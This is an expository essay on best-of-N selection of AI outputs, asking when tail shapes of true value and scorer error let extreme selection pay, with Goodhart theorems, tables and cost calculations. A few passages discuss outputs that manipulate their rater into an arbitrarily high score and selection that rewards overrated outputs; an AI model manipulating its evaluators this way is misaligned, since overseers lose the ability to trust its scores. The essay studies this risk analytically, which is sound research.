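# Is the true value of AI outputs heavy-tailed enough for extreme selection to pay?

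## Choosing the highest-scoring output, and why the tails matter

Best-of-N selection is a simple way to get better work out of an AI system without retraining it. The system produces N candidate outputs, a scorer gives each one a number, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The scorer can be a person, a test suite, a proof checker, or a reward model (a neural network that imitates human ratings). More candidates take more computing time and raise the top score. Whether they also improve the work depends on how widely output quality varies and how large the scorer's errors can be, and mostly on the extreme upper end of both.

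Suppose an AI writes 10,000 research proposals, a rater scores all of them, and a laboratory carries out the one with the highest score. That proposal is probably better than one picked at random. It is probably also worse than its score suggests, because a proposal can rank first among 10,000 by being good or by being overrated, and the laboratory can't tell which from the score alone.

Researchers have done something close to this. The team behind *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) had a language model write 4,000 seed ideas on each research topic and then used a reranker to look for the "diamond in the rough". Their intuition was that only a small fraction of the ideas might be any good, which is already a guess about the tail of value. (Only about 5% of the ideas survived the removal of near-duplicates, so the reranker had roughly 200 distinct ideas per topic to choose from.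 A nominal N can flatter the search.)

The raters in such a setup make many mistakes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77% of the 92 pairs, and the model Claude Fable 5 matched their preferences on 60%, where chance would give 50%. The researchers had reported strong confidence on these pairs, so ordinary pairs are presumably harder. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who judged ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. The scientists also favored ideas that resembled their own, so an expert's rating can differ from an idea's true value too.

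### Value, error and score

Write V for the true value of an output, meaning how good it really is for the purpose at hand. Write U for its score, and X for the error, the score minus the true value. Then

U = V + X.

A positive X means that the scorer overrates the output. The simplest version of the model also makes the strong assumption that V and X are independent, so knowing how good an output is doesn't help predict the scorer's error.

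In the textbook case, the true value V and the error X both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top score among the 10,000 proposals will be around 5.4. Since value and error have the same spread, each accounts on average for half of that score, so the winner's expected true value is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. About one proposal in 300 is that good, so the laboratory does benefit from the selection, but the gain is small for 10,000 proposals. If the rater's errors have twice the standard deviation, the winner's expected true value drops to about 1.7, a level that about one proposal in 23 reaches.

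The equation needs V and U in the same units, but real ratings are often marks from 1 to 10. This matters less for picking the winner, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, and stretching the scale doesn't change that ranking. But if forty proposals all get a 10, the choice among them is left to chance. The units of V do matter, because V has to measure what the user actually cares about. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of an AI that trades stocks. Its profits are heavy-tailed, and if a designer squeezes them into a fixed range to tame the tail, the AI has no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

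### Two models of selection

In one model of selection, the user fixes a threshold t, discards every output that scores below it, and takes any output that passes. Selecting harder means raising t, and the goal is a high E[V | U ≥ t], the average true value V among outputs whose score U is at least t. In the other model, best-of-N, the user draws N outputs and takes the one with the highest score.

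For large N, best-of-N is nearly the same as selecting with a threshold that one output in N can pass. The threshold version makes proofs easier, but people use best-of-N in practice. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works with the winner's position u in the overall distribution of scores, where u = 0.99 means the 99th percentile. That position has density N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. At N = 64, the winner has about an even chance of lying above the 99th percentile. At N = 10,000, it almost always lies in the top 0.1%, and it lies in the top 0.01% about 63% of the time.

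Either way, what the scorer does with ordinary outputs hardly matters once N is large. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how badly averages can mislead here. They consider problems with right and wrong answers, where best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Say both groups have normally distributed scores, and right answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers vary more (σ_w > σ_c). More sampling then helps at first and later hurts, because the wide group eventually produces the highest maximum. The rough turning point is

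n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If right answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is a quarter of a point larger, n* is about 3,000. A developer who tested the scorer only up to N = 64 would see only steady improvement.

### Light, heavy and bounded tails

The tail function of V is the probability P(V > v) as a function of v. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if, for every μ > 0, e^(μv)·P(V > v) is unbounded as v grows. This means that its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. All other distributions are light-tailed.

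Human height is approximately normal and so light-tailed. American men average 5 feet 9 inches, and few differ from that by more than 10 inches. The exponential distribution, a standard model for the wait until the next phone call at a switchboard, is on the boundary between light and heavy tails and is classed as light. A bounded quantity, such as an exam mark out of 100, has a maximum, where its tail function reaches zero.

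The power law is the best-known heavy tail. Its tail function falls like v^(−α), where α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Wealth and city sizes are the usual examples. The variance is infinite when α is below 2, and the mean is also infinite when α is 1 or less. A lognormal quantity has a logarithm that is normally distributed. It arises when many independent factors multiply together, as in the price of a share after years of random percentage changes. Its tail is lighter than any power law's but heavier than any exponential's.

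The table gives the chance of a value far above the typical one, taking the median as typical.

| Distribution | Over 10 times the median | Over 100 times the median |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded (exam mark, median 60 of 100) | impossible | impossible |
| Normal, standard deviation equal to the median | 1 in 9 × 10^18 | about 1 in 10^2131 |
| Exponential | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 10^30 |
| Lognormal, standard deviation of the logarithm 1 | 1 in 94 | about 1 in 485,000 |
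| Power law, α = 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Power law, α = 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |

The normal row makes extreme values more likely than they are for actual heights. With a standard deviation of about 3 inches, the odds against a man being ten times the median height are a number with more than 9,000 digits. This lognormal gives a higher probability than the power law with α = 2 of exceeding ten times the median, but a lower probability of exceeding a hundred times. The order can change because the classes describe what happens in the limit, and a real search stops before reaching it.

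That caveat applies to AI outputs generally. A model with a finite context window can produce only finitely many texts, so the value V of its output has a maximum and is never strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. This seems like the right definition for what follows, because the shape of the tail matters only over the range that selection can reach.

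### A compromise or one big term

The exponential is the dividing line because of how two quantities behave when their sum is large, as it is for a proposal with a very high U.

If two independent standard normal variables sum to 8, a split of 4 and 4 is about nine million times as likely as a split of 8 and 0. The normal density falls so steeply that one very extreme value is far less likely than two fairly extreme ones, so both variables nearly always contribute substantially to a large sum. If two independent power-law variables with α = 2 and a minimum of 1 sum to 100, a split of 99 and 1 is about 16,000 times as likely as a split of 50 and 50. For two independent exponential variables with the same rate, every split of a given total is equally likely.

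In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman calls the normal pattern the conspiracy principle and the heavy-tailed pattern the catastrophe principle, and illustrates them with a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to about 300 feet, many are probably a little over six feet tall. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one student is probably a celebrity with about a million.

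Subexponential distributions obey the catastrophe principle in an exact sense. A distribution is subexponential if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) tends to 2 as x grows. When x is high, the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds it is also about twice the chance that a single draw does, so the sum exceeds x essentially only when one of the draws exceeds x by itself. Power laws and lognormals both qualify, and heavy-tailed distributions that don't are mostly curiosities. (Some probabilists use the same word for tails that fall at least exponentially fast, which is almost the opposite.) *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) points out that the long dispute over whether some dataset follows a power law or a lognormal doesn't matter for sums, since the largest term dominates in both cases. The distinction does matter for how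 fast the best of N improves.

In the example of the 10,000 proposals, the two terms in each score are the proposal's value, V, and the rater's error, X. If both are normal, the winner is somewhat good and somewhat overrated. If both have the same heavy tail, a winner with an extreme score is almost certainly either an outstanding proposal that the rater judged about right or an ordinary one that the rater judged wildly wrong, with even odds. If one term has a clearly heavier tail, that term nearly always accounts for the winner's extreme score. Statisticians already knew a version of this from the problem of outliers. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) traces it to a 2012 review by Anthony O'Hagan and Luis Pericchi, in which the result depends on how fast the tails of signal and noise decline relative to each other. When the noise has the fatter tail, a sufficiently surprising measurement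 should be ignored.

### Where the question arose

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa applied the question to AI in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They were considering how to get alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend, from an AI that is not itself aligned. They modeled this as drawing a random document from all strings of 10,000 bits, conditional on a high human rating. In this model, V is how much the document's plan would contribute to the future, and X is the error in the human's rating.

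They concluded that, if V and X are independent, extreme selection delivers a plan no better than a random one when V is light-tailed and X is heavy-tailed, or when both are heavy-tailed and X is much heavier. "We don't know whether V is heavy- or light-tailed in real life", they wrote, so they advised playing safe by making X light-tailed. This turns a large part of alignment into the search for an evaluator that never makes enormous mistakes.

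They flagged two assumptions as strong and false in practice. The first is that training an AI on ratings is the same as drawing documents and keeping the best ones. The second is that V and X are independent. Ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to judge, although some very good outputs, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. A commenter on the post took the second point further, arguing that a proposal containing superhumanly clever manipulation breaks the link between rating and quality altogether. The commenter didn't expect that to look anything like independent random noise. I don't see how the simple model could account for this objection, which applies to any scorer that an output can influence.

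A version of this scenario was in use by August 2026. Anthropic had AI agents devise training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best method beat ideas from experienced human researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The scores measure U in the notation above, because they came from benchmarks and automated audits, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes such evaluations as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

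Thomas and Kwa's open question about V contains two questions, and a favorable answer to one doesn't settle the other. The first is whether V has a heavier tail than X, which determines whether an extreme score indicates an excellent output or a large error. The second is whether V's tail is heavy enough for selection to repay its cost. With a perfect rater, X is always zero, so V has the heavier tail. But if V is normal, going from 10,000 proposals to a million raises the expected best only from about 3.9 standard deviations to about 4.9, so the laboratory could still waste its money on the extra 990,000 proposals. Under a power law with α = 2, the same increase makes the best proposal about ten times as valuable.

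## What follows if true value has the heavier tail

The favorable case comes almost free from a theorem about the unfavorable one. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues takes the true value V and the error X to be independent, and assumes three more things:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a linear factor, meaning that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows, for some p > 1.

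It follows that E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V], the average value of a random output.

The score U = V + X is symmetric in V and X, so the theorem still holds if we swap them, as Thomas and Kwa noted in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. Suppose that V is subexponential, X has a finite mean, and X's tail is lighter than V's by more than a linear factor. Then, as the user raises the threshold t, the average error among the outputs that pass, E[X | U ≥ t], approaches the average error among all outputs, E[X].

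Getting from there to V takes one line. Since V = U − X,

E[V | U ≥ t] = E[U | U ≥ t] − E[X | U ≥ t].

The first term on the right is at least t, because every surviving output scores at least t. The second approaches E[X] as t rises, so the expected true value is at least about t − E[X] and grows without limit. If the scorer is right on average, E[X] is zero, and outputs that score above a high t are worth at least about t on average.

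To show that selection leaves the average error about the same, the proof divides the possible errors into four ranges. Among errors of ordinary size, selection barely favors overrated outputs, because a heavy tail is nearly flat far out. If V follows a power law with tail index α = 3, V > 98 is only 6% more likely than V > 100, so an output that the scorer overrates by two points is only 6% more likely to pass a threshold of 100 than one it scores correctly. Large negative errors are already rare, and selection makes them rarer. An output with a fairly large positive error would also need a fairly large value to pass, and the catastrophe principle rules out that combination. The remaining errors, of about t or more, can carry a mediocre output over the threshold by themselves.

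This last range explains the "more than a linear factor". An error that does the whole job adds about t to the total, so it must be rarer than a comparably large value by more than a factor of t, or it will shift the average. For two power laws, this means that the tail indices must differ by more than 1. If V has index 3 and X has index 3.5, the theorem doesn't apply, and the expected error grows like √t. That is still a vanishing share of a score of t, so V does nearly all the work anyway. (The same arithmetic softens the unfavorable case. With the indices the other way round, the error accounts for nearly all of an extreme score, but expected value still creeps up like √t.)

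### Very light errors are enough

Gain can be unlimited even if true value isn't heavy-tailed. Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues again assumes that V and X are independent. V must have a finite mean and no upper limit, but its tail can otherwise have any shape. If the error X has a tail light enough that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows, then E[V | U > t] tends to infinity.

Normally distributed errors qualify because an error above five standard deviations is less than 1% as likely as one above four, and this ratio keeps falling with each additional standard deviation.

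To see why this is enough, we can compare outputs worth less than any level c with outputs worth more than c + 1. An output in the lower group needs an error above t − c to pass the threshold t, while one in the higher group can pass with an error at least one point smaller. As t grows, the chance that an error above t − c − 1 also exceeds t − c falls toward zero. The lower group's share of the outputs that pass therefore falls toward zero too, even if that group was a billion times larger at the start. Since this holds for every c, the expected value of the outputs that pass grows without limit as t rises.

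The condition requires more than a light-tailed error. An exponential error is light-tailed but fails the condition, because the ratio is the same at every t. Suppose X is exponential with mean 1 and V is exponential with mean 1/2. Raising the selection threshold increases the expected value of V from 1/2 toward 1, but never above 1.

Selection keeps working under heavier-tailed errors when true value is itself heavy-tailed. If V follows a power law with index 3, the gain from selection grows without limit under exponential errors, lognormal errors, and power-law errors with an index above 4. If V is normal, the gain levels off under exponential errors and eventually disappears under the other two.

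Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N for N from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials at each N. They drew the true value V from either a normal distribution or a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail of index 10, and gave V twice the standard deviation of the error. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising with N for both kinds of V. With errors that were lognormal or t-distributed with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, it rose and then began to fall at an N of about 100 to 1,000 in five of the six combinations of V and error.

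In one of those five, V is t-distributed and the error is lognormal. V has the heavier tail in the limit, because its power-law tail eventually lies above any lognormal's, so by the exchanged theorem value should dominate. The error dominated in the simulation because the tails cross so far out. If the error is a standard lognormal rescaled to the simulation's standard deviation, V's tail doesn't rise above the error's until a level that fewer than one output in 10^60 reaches.

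### Three pairs at the same threshold

Suppose V follows a power law (a Pareto distribution) with α = 3 and a minimum of 1, X is standard normal, and we keep only outputs with U > 10. The table shows this case, the case with the two distributions swapped, and the case where both V and X are standard normal.

| True value V | Error X | Expected V | Expected X | Outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
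| Pareto | normal | 14.5 | 0.31 | 1 in 940 |
| normal | Pareto | 0.31 | 14.5 | 1 in 940 |
| normal | normal | 5.1 | 5.1 | 1 in 1.3 trillion |

In the first row, true value makes up about 98% of the average surviving score. The expected value of 14.5 is well above the threshold because a few very large values raise the mean. Half of the survivors are worth less than about 12.3.

In the second row, the user would have done better with a lower threshold. Expected value rises to about 1.3 at a threshold near 3, then falls to 0.77 at 5 and 0.31 at 10, and keeps falling toward zero, the average for unselected outputs.

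The third row shows that the guarantee in Theorem 6 can have little practical value. Half of the score is real, and expected value keeps growing as long as the threshold does. But a laboratory that can generate 940 proposals can't generate 1.3 trillion. Doubling the threshold to 20 takes about eight times as many outputs in the first row and about 10^33 times as many in the third.

The rows also differ in how far the user can trust the order of the finalists. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between a goal and its measure among only the top-scoring options. That correlation tends to 1 when both goal and error follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, and to 0, though very slowly, when both are normal. It is about 0.99 for the finalists in the first row, so the highest-scoring one is very probably the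 best. It is about 0.14 for those in the third row, where all the finalists are good but their order is a weak guide to which is better.

### When the error depends on the value

Everything so far assumes that V and X are independent, which is hard to believe of a real scorer. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical sequel to Thomas and Kwa's post, explains why independence guarantees that selection does at least as well on average as a random pick. If the error is fixed at some x, an output passes the threshold when V ≥ t − x, and cutting off the low end of a distribution can't reduce its mean. This holds for every x, so it also holds when averaged over x.

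Without independence, the floor goes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, yet the expected goal falls to minus infinity as the threshold rises. In their example the goal is never above zero, and the error has a power-law tail that gets slightly heavier as the goal gets worse. The scorer looks equally reliable everywhere by the usual measures. But extreme scores come from wherever the tail is heaviest, and that is among the worst options. (The fall is slow. The expected goal declines roughly like the square root of the logarithm of the threshold.)

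Light-tailed errors don't remove the problem. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is standard normal and the scorer makes no errors when V is outside the interval from −1 to 1. Inside the interval, the error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Although the scorer is unbiased at every value of V, expected value stops growing. An excellent output with V = 4 scores 4, while mediocre outputs with lucky errors score 10.

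The paper gives the limit of expected value in this example as 0, apparently by mistake. Among the mediocre outputs, those near V = 1 need the least luck to pass, so they come to dominate the selection and the limit is 1. A theorem by Gui and colleagues about bounded values with normal errors implies the same. The main point still holds. At a threshold of 10, expected value is about 0.57, compared with about 2.1 if the scorer made the same normal errors about every output. Improving the scorer's judgment of the best outputs made selection worse because those outputs had also needed lucky errors to pass.

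Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded values. If the error is normal but its standard deviation varies with true value, selecting for extreme scores leads to the true value at which errors are largest. They also simulated this with an average true value of 0 and N up to 512. When errors were largest for the best outputs, more sampling helped throughout. When errors were largest for the worst outputs, the winner's true value eventually fell as N grew in four of six settings, and in one it ended up below random selection. A scorer in one of the failing settings still had a rank accuracy of 83%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little sign of the problem.

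The direction of the dependence matters as much as its presence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens when goal and discrepancy are correlated normals. With a = Var(V), b = Var(X) and c = Cov(V, X), expected true value above a high threshold t is about

t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If true value V has a larger variance (a) than the scoring error X (b), then a + c is positive for any possible covariance c, and expected value grows without limit as the threshold rises. With a = 1 and b = 1/4, true value makes up 80% of the score if V and X are uncorrelated. The share is 71% if c = 1/4, where the scorer tends to overrate good outputs, and 100% if c = −1/4, where it tends to underrate them. When the errors vary more than the values, expected value can fall as the threshold rises. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it falls by a quarter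 of a point for every point added to the threshold.

The second case pairs an exponential goal with a power-law discrepancy that is large mainly when the goal is small. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls to 0, its worst possible value, whereas an independent discrepancy with the same tail would return it to its average of 1. If the discrepancy has tail index 2 and a minimum of 1, the expected goal at a threshold of 100 is about 0.0001.

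In all of these examples, V has a light upper tail or a maximum. If V has a power-law tail instead, much of the problem disappears. Suppose V is positive and, as x grows, errors larger than x in either direction become vanishingly rare compared with values above x. Then nearly all outputs that pass a high threshold t have true values close to t or higher, even if V and X are not independent.

An output worth less than 0.9t can pass only if the scorer overrates it by more than 0.1t. Errors that large are vanishingly rare compared with values above 0.1t. Under a power law, values above 0.1t are 10^α times as common as values above t, which is a fixed multiple, so the errors are also vanishingly rare compared with values above t. Outputs worth more than 1.1t nearly always pass, since they fail only if the scorer underrates them by more than 0.1t. The same argument works for any margin, however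 small. This seems to be the best theoretical reason to hope that value is heavy-tailed. It replaces an implausible assumption about how errors arise with a question about how often very large errors occur, which might at least be measurable (the section on scorers' errors covers the measurements).

Manipulation is the hard case for that hope. The commenter who raised it on the 2023 post was worried more broadly that a scorer can do well on familiar cases and fail on unfamiliar ones. For example, smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dolls than humans. Suppose that one output in a million can persuade the rater to give it any score, however high. Then the probability of an error above any given size is at least one in a million, and no tail of V can make up for that. A user who draws 10,000 outputs has about a 1% chance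 of getting a manipulative one, but a user who draws 100 million will get about a hundred and end up selecting one of them.

The outcome changes if manipulation can only achieve a limited score. If that limit is 50 and V is Pareto with α = 3, about eight outputs in a million are truly worth more than 50, so the winner among a million is usually genuine. With α = 2, there are about 400 such outputs. If V is normal, there are none, and a manipulated output wins.

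### Errors that grow with the value

Error can also depend on true value in a more ordinary way, by scaling with the thing being judged. Eric Neyman's *How Much Do You Believe Your Results?* (2023) led to an argument about this kind of error. Neyman imagines a government program that tests 2,000 health interventions in randomized trials. Quality and trial error are both normally distributed with the same spread, so half of a measured effect is real. If the error has three times the spread, the real share is 10%.

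A commenter objected that the quality of interventions is fat-tailed, and that if the best one is ten standard deviations above the mean, a normally distributed error hardly matters. The commenter added that trial errors should be close to normal because a trial averages over many participants. Neyman answered that the size of the error is uncertain and might be proportional to the size of the effect. The commenter replied that the best interventions are orders of magnitude better than average, while the noisiest trials are probably not orders of magnitude noisier than average.

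The commenter seems to be right about large trials. But a person or model rating a research plan has no participants to average over. A rater who can be wrong by a factor of three about a small project can presumably be wrong by the same factor about a big one.

We can model this as U = V · M, where M is a positive multiplier independent of V. When M = 2, the score is twice the output's true value. The error is then X = V · (M − 1), which depends on V. If V follows a power law, the error typically has a tail as heavy as V's. None of the results above covers this case.

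The relevant tool is Breiman's theorem, which *Tail Behavior of Randomly Weighted Sums* (2010) traces to a 1965 paper. If V has a power-law tail with index α, and M has a finite moment slightly above the α-th, then for large t

P(V · M > t) ≈ E[M^α] · P(V > t).

The score inherits V's tail index, and the multiplier only changes the constant in front. (*A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* (2024) takes up the case where the two factors depend on each other.) The factor M^α has a simple origin. An output that the scorer inflates M times needs a true value of only t/M to pass, and under a power law such values are M^α times as common as values of t. The same calculation for a Pareto V with α > 1 gives

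E[V | U > t] = t · α/(α − 1) · E[M^(α−1)] / E[M^α].

The expected score among the same outputs is t · α/(α − 1), so the last fraction is the share of the apparent value that is real. Because that fraction doesn't contain t, the user should discount an extreme score by the same percentage however extreme it is, and expected true value keeps growing in proportion to the threshold.

The discount can be steep. With α = 2 and M lognormal (μ = 0, σ = 1), the real share is e^(−1.5), or about 22%, at every large t. The median multiplier is about 7.4 among the selected outputs, compared with 1 among all outputs. Part of the discount comes from poor calibration, since M has a mean of 1.65 and the scorer therefore overrates outputs on average. Rescaling the scores so that M has mean 1 raises the real share to e^(−1), or about 37%, without changing which outputs are selected.

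That last fact suggests it is better to judge a scorer by the true value of the outputs it picks, because a user mostly cares about their quality and can discount the scores afterwards. A perfect scorer that kept the same fraction of outputs would also find values proportional to a power of N. In this example, the noisy scorer's survivors are worth about 61% as much as the perfect scorer's, at every large N and in any units. So a scorer can still deliver most of the benefit of selection when error makes up nearly 80% of its top scores.

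Here too, the gain stops growing if M has the heavier power-law tail, but it doesn't vanish as it does with additive errors. If V has tail index 4 and a minimum of 1, and M has tail index 2, selection raises the expected value of V from 1.33 to at most 2.

If V is lognormal rather than Pareto, the real share of a score shrinks as the score grows. Let the logarithms of V and M both be standard normal. On the logarithmic scale we again have two equal normals, so half of the *logarithm* of an extreme score is real. An output that scores 100 then has an expected true value of about 13, or 13% of its score. At a score of 10,000, the expected true value is about 128, or only 1.3%. Expected true value still grows without limit, roughly as the square root of the score, but the user has to discount each new record more heavily than the last. In practice, a search will rarely reach the heaviest discounts,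 since about one output in 1,800 scores above 100 and only one in 27 billion above 10,000.

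## How fast the best of N improves, and when more sampling repays its cost

We assume throughout this section that the scorer is perfect, so the output with the highest score is also the most valuable. More sampling can't make the selected output worse, but it costs money, and the gain from each extra output may be tiny.

Write M for the true value of the best of N outputs, and F̄(v) for the tail function P(V > v). Then F̄(M) is the chance that the next output will beat the current best. It varies from one search to another, because M does. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proved that N·F̄(M) converges to a standard exponential variable (one with mean 1) as N grows. The theorem requires only that V is continuous and that its tail function strictly decreases over the range of possible values. (Jones needed it for a model of economic growth, which the next section takes up.)

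The proof is short. Since the draws are independent, all N outputs are worth v or less with probability (1 − F̄(v))^N. Now pick a number m between 0 and N, and let v be the level that a single output exceeds with probability m/N. N·F̄(M) is at least m exactly when M is no higher than v, so

P(N·F̄(M) ≥ m) = (1 − m/N)^N.

As N grows, the right-hand side tends to e^(−m), which is the tail function of the standard exponential.

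Whether the distribution of V is bounded, normal or a power law, there is a 90% chance that between one in 195,000 and one in 3,300 outputs would beat the best of 10,000.

### Records come at the same rate everywhere

The chance that the next draw sets a record is about 1/N for any continuous distribution. Jones compares it to the chance that today is the hottest of many days in Palo Alto. If the days are independent and alike, any of them could be the hottest, so today has the same chance as the rest. To be exact, draw number N sets a record with probability 1/N, and the expected number of records in a search is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. That comes to about 9.8 for 10,000 draws and 14.4 for a million. The last 990,000 draws therefore set between four and five records on average, however heavy the tail is. (Pass-or-fail value is different, because nothing can beat an output that has passed.)

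So the tail determines only how large the records are. When draw number N sets one, the old best drops to second place, and the size of the record is the gap between the best and second-best of N draws. This gives an exact formula for what draw number N adds on average:

expected gain from draw N = (expected gap between best and second-best of N) / N.

Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, calculated the expected gap between the best and second-best of N draws for many distributions, to study how much more a firm can charge when it is a customer's favorite among N. If value is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the gap is 1/(N + 1), which quickly approaches zero. For a standard normal it shrinks very slowly, from about 0.54 among 10 draws to 0.20 among a million. For an exponential with mean 1, it is exactly 1 at every N. For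 lognormals and power laws the gap grows with N, so new records get larger on average even as they become rarer. With a Pareto distribution (α = 2, minimum 1), the gap is about 2.8 among 10 draws and 886 among a million.

### How the best grows

By Jones's theorem, the best of N lies near the level that one output in N exceeds. Solving F̄(v) = 1/N gives the rate of growth in each case:

- **Uniform on [0, 1].** Here 1 − v = 1/N, so the best falls short of the ceiling by about 1/N.
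- **Standard normal.** The tail falls roughly like e^(−v²/2), so v is about √(2 ln N).
- **Exponential with mean 1.** From e^(−v) = 1/N we get v = ln N. Ten times as many draws always add about 2.3.
- **Lognormal.** The logarithm is normal with standard deviation σ, so v is about exp(σ√(2 ln N)) when the median is 1.
- **Power law with minimum 1.** From v^(−α) = 1/N we get v = N^(1/α).

The table gives the expected value of the best output.

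| True value V | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.91 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| Standard normal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1, median 1 | 5.6 | 13.6 | 50 | 134 |
| Pareto, α = 2, minimum 1 | 5.7 | 17.7 | 177 | 1,772 |

The lognormal and the Pareto are almost level at N = 10 but differ by a factor of 13 at N = 1 million, so a developer who has only tried small searches has little evidence about which distribution applies.

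In the normal row, the best of N rises very little as N grows. Gabaix and colleagues give the example of a shopper whose valuations of toothpaste brands are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1. They calculate that being able to choose among a million brands is worth at most about $5.25 a tube.

Some of the growth formulas become accurate only slowly as N increases. At N = 100, √(2 ln N) is 3.0, while the true expectation is 2.5. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) uses a version for best-of-N that subtracts (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N)), which gives 2.4. For the lognormal, a small error in the exponent causes a large error in the result. At a million draws, the simple formula gives 192 instead of 134. Jones's table of growth rates leaves out the √2 in the lognormal's exponent, apparently because Jones considered it an unimportant constant, but omitting it lowers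 the result from 192 to 41.

Gains can also continue over many draws when value has a ceiling. In one distribution that Gabaix and colleagues consider, values lie between 0 and 1, and the probability of exceeding v is e^(−v/(1−v)). The best of a million draws is still about 7% below the ceiling because values near the top are rare.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved an upper limit on growth of this kind. They assume that the reward, which is the score U in the notation used here, is sub-Weibull. This means that for some positive θ and K,

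P(|U| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ).

A normal reward satisfies this condition with θ = 2 and an exponential one with θ = 1, while values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails. Under this condition, best-of-N can raise the expected reward by at most order (ln N)^(1/θ). For θ = 1/2, going from 10,000 draws to a million multiplies that limit by 2.25. The exponent can't be made smaller, because the gain grows at this rate when rewards have a Weibull tail.

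With a perfect scorer, the limit also applies to true value. It doesn't cover the last two rows of the table, because lognormal and power-law tails fall more slowly than exp(−t^θ) for every positive θ. The assumption therefore excludes the cases in which extreme selection gains most. The limit is also only an upper bound. Uniformly distributed value, for example, meets the condition for every θ, yet sampling beyond a hundred draws adds almost nothing.

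With an imperfect scorer, the result limits only how far the score can rise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N avoids severe forms of catastrophic Goodhart under sub-Weibull rewards, which is reasonable for runaway scores but doesn't carry over to value. Suppose V is normal and the error X has a Weibull tail with θ = 1/2. The score stays within the limit, but by the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, extreme selection eventually returns an output no better than a random one.

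### When another draw pays

Let each draw cost c, in the same units as V. Another draw is worth taking if its expected gain exceeds c. By the formula above, the best N is roughly where the expected gap divided by N falls to c.

When c = 0.001, the condition for uniform value is 1/(N(N + 1)) = 0.001, so the best N is 31. For the exponential, the condition is 1/N = 0.001, so the best N is 1,000. The normal's gap is about 0.32 in the relevant range, so its best N is about 320. For the Pareto with α = 2, the expected best is about √(πN), and each extra draw adds about √π/(2√N). Setting this equal to c gives N = π/(4c²), or about 785,000.

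de Treville, Petty and Wager (2014), in *Economies of Extremes*, report general formulas from earlier work on testing product designs. If the tail is like an exponential's with scale b, the best number of tests is b/c. If it is a power law with scale b, the best number is

[b·Γ(1 − 1/α) / (cα)]^(α/(α−1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. (This needs α above 1. Otherwise the mean is infinite and no finite N is best.)

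When outputs become cheaper to generate, the user should spend more on search if value follows a power law, but not if it is exponential. If the cost per output falls tenfold, the user should draw ten times as many outputs under exponential value, so total spending stays at 1. Under the Pareto with α = 2, the user should draw a hundred times as many and spend ten times as much.

The figure of 785,000 depends on the power law holding for values above 1,000. One output in 10,000 reaches a value of 100. If no output could be worth more than that, the best N would be only about 12,000.

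A large search can also be worth its cost when the tail is light. If value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1 million and each draw costs $1, the best N is about 210,000. Because the tail is light, though, most of the gain comes early, and the first 1,000 draws secure about three-quarters of the net benefit.

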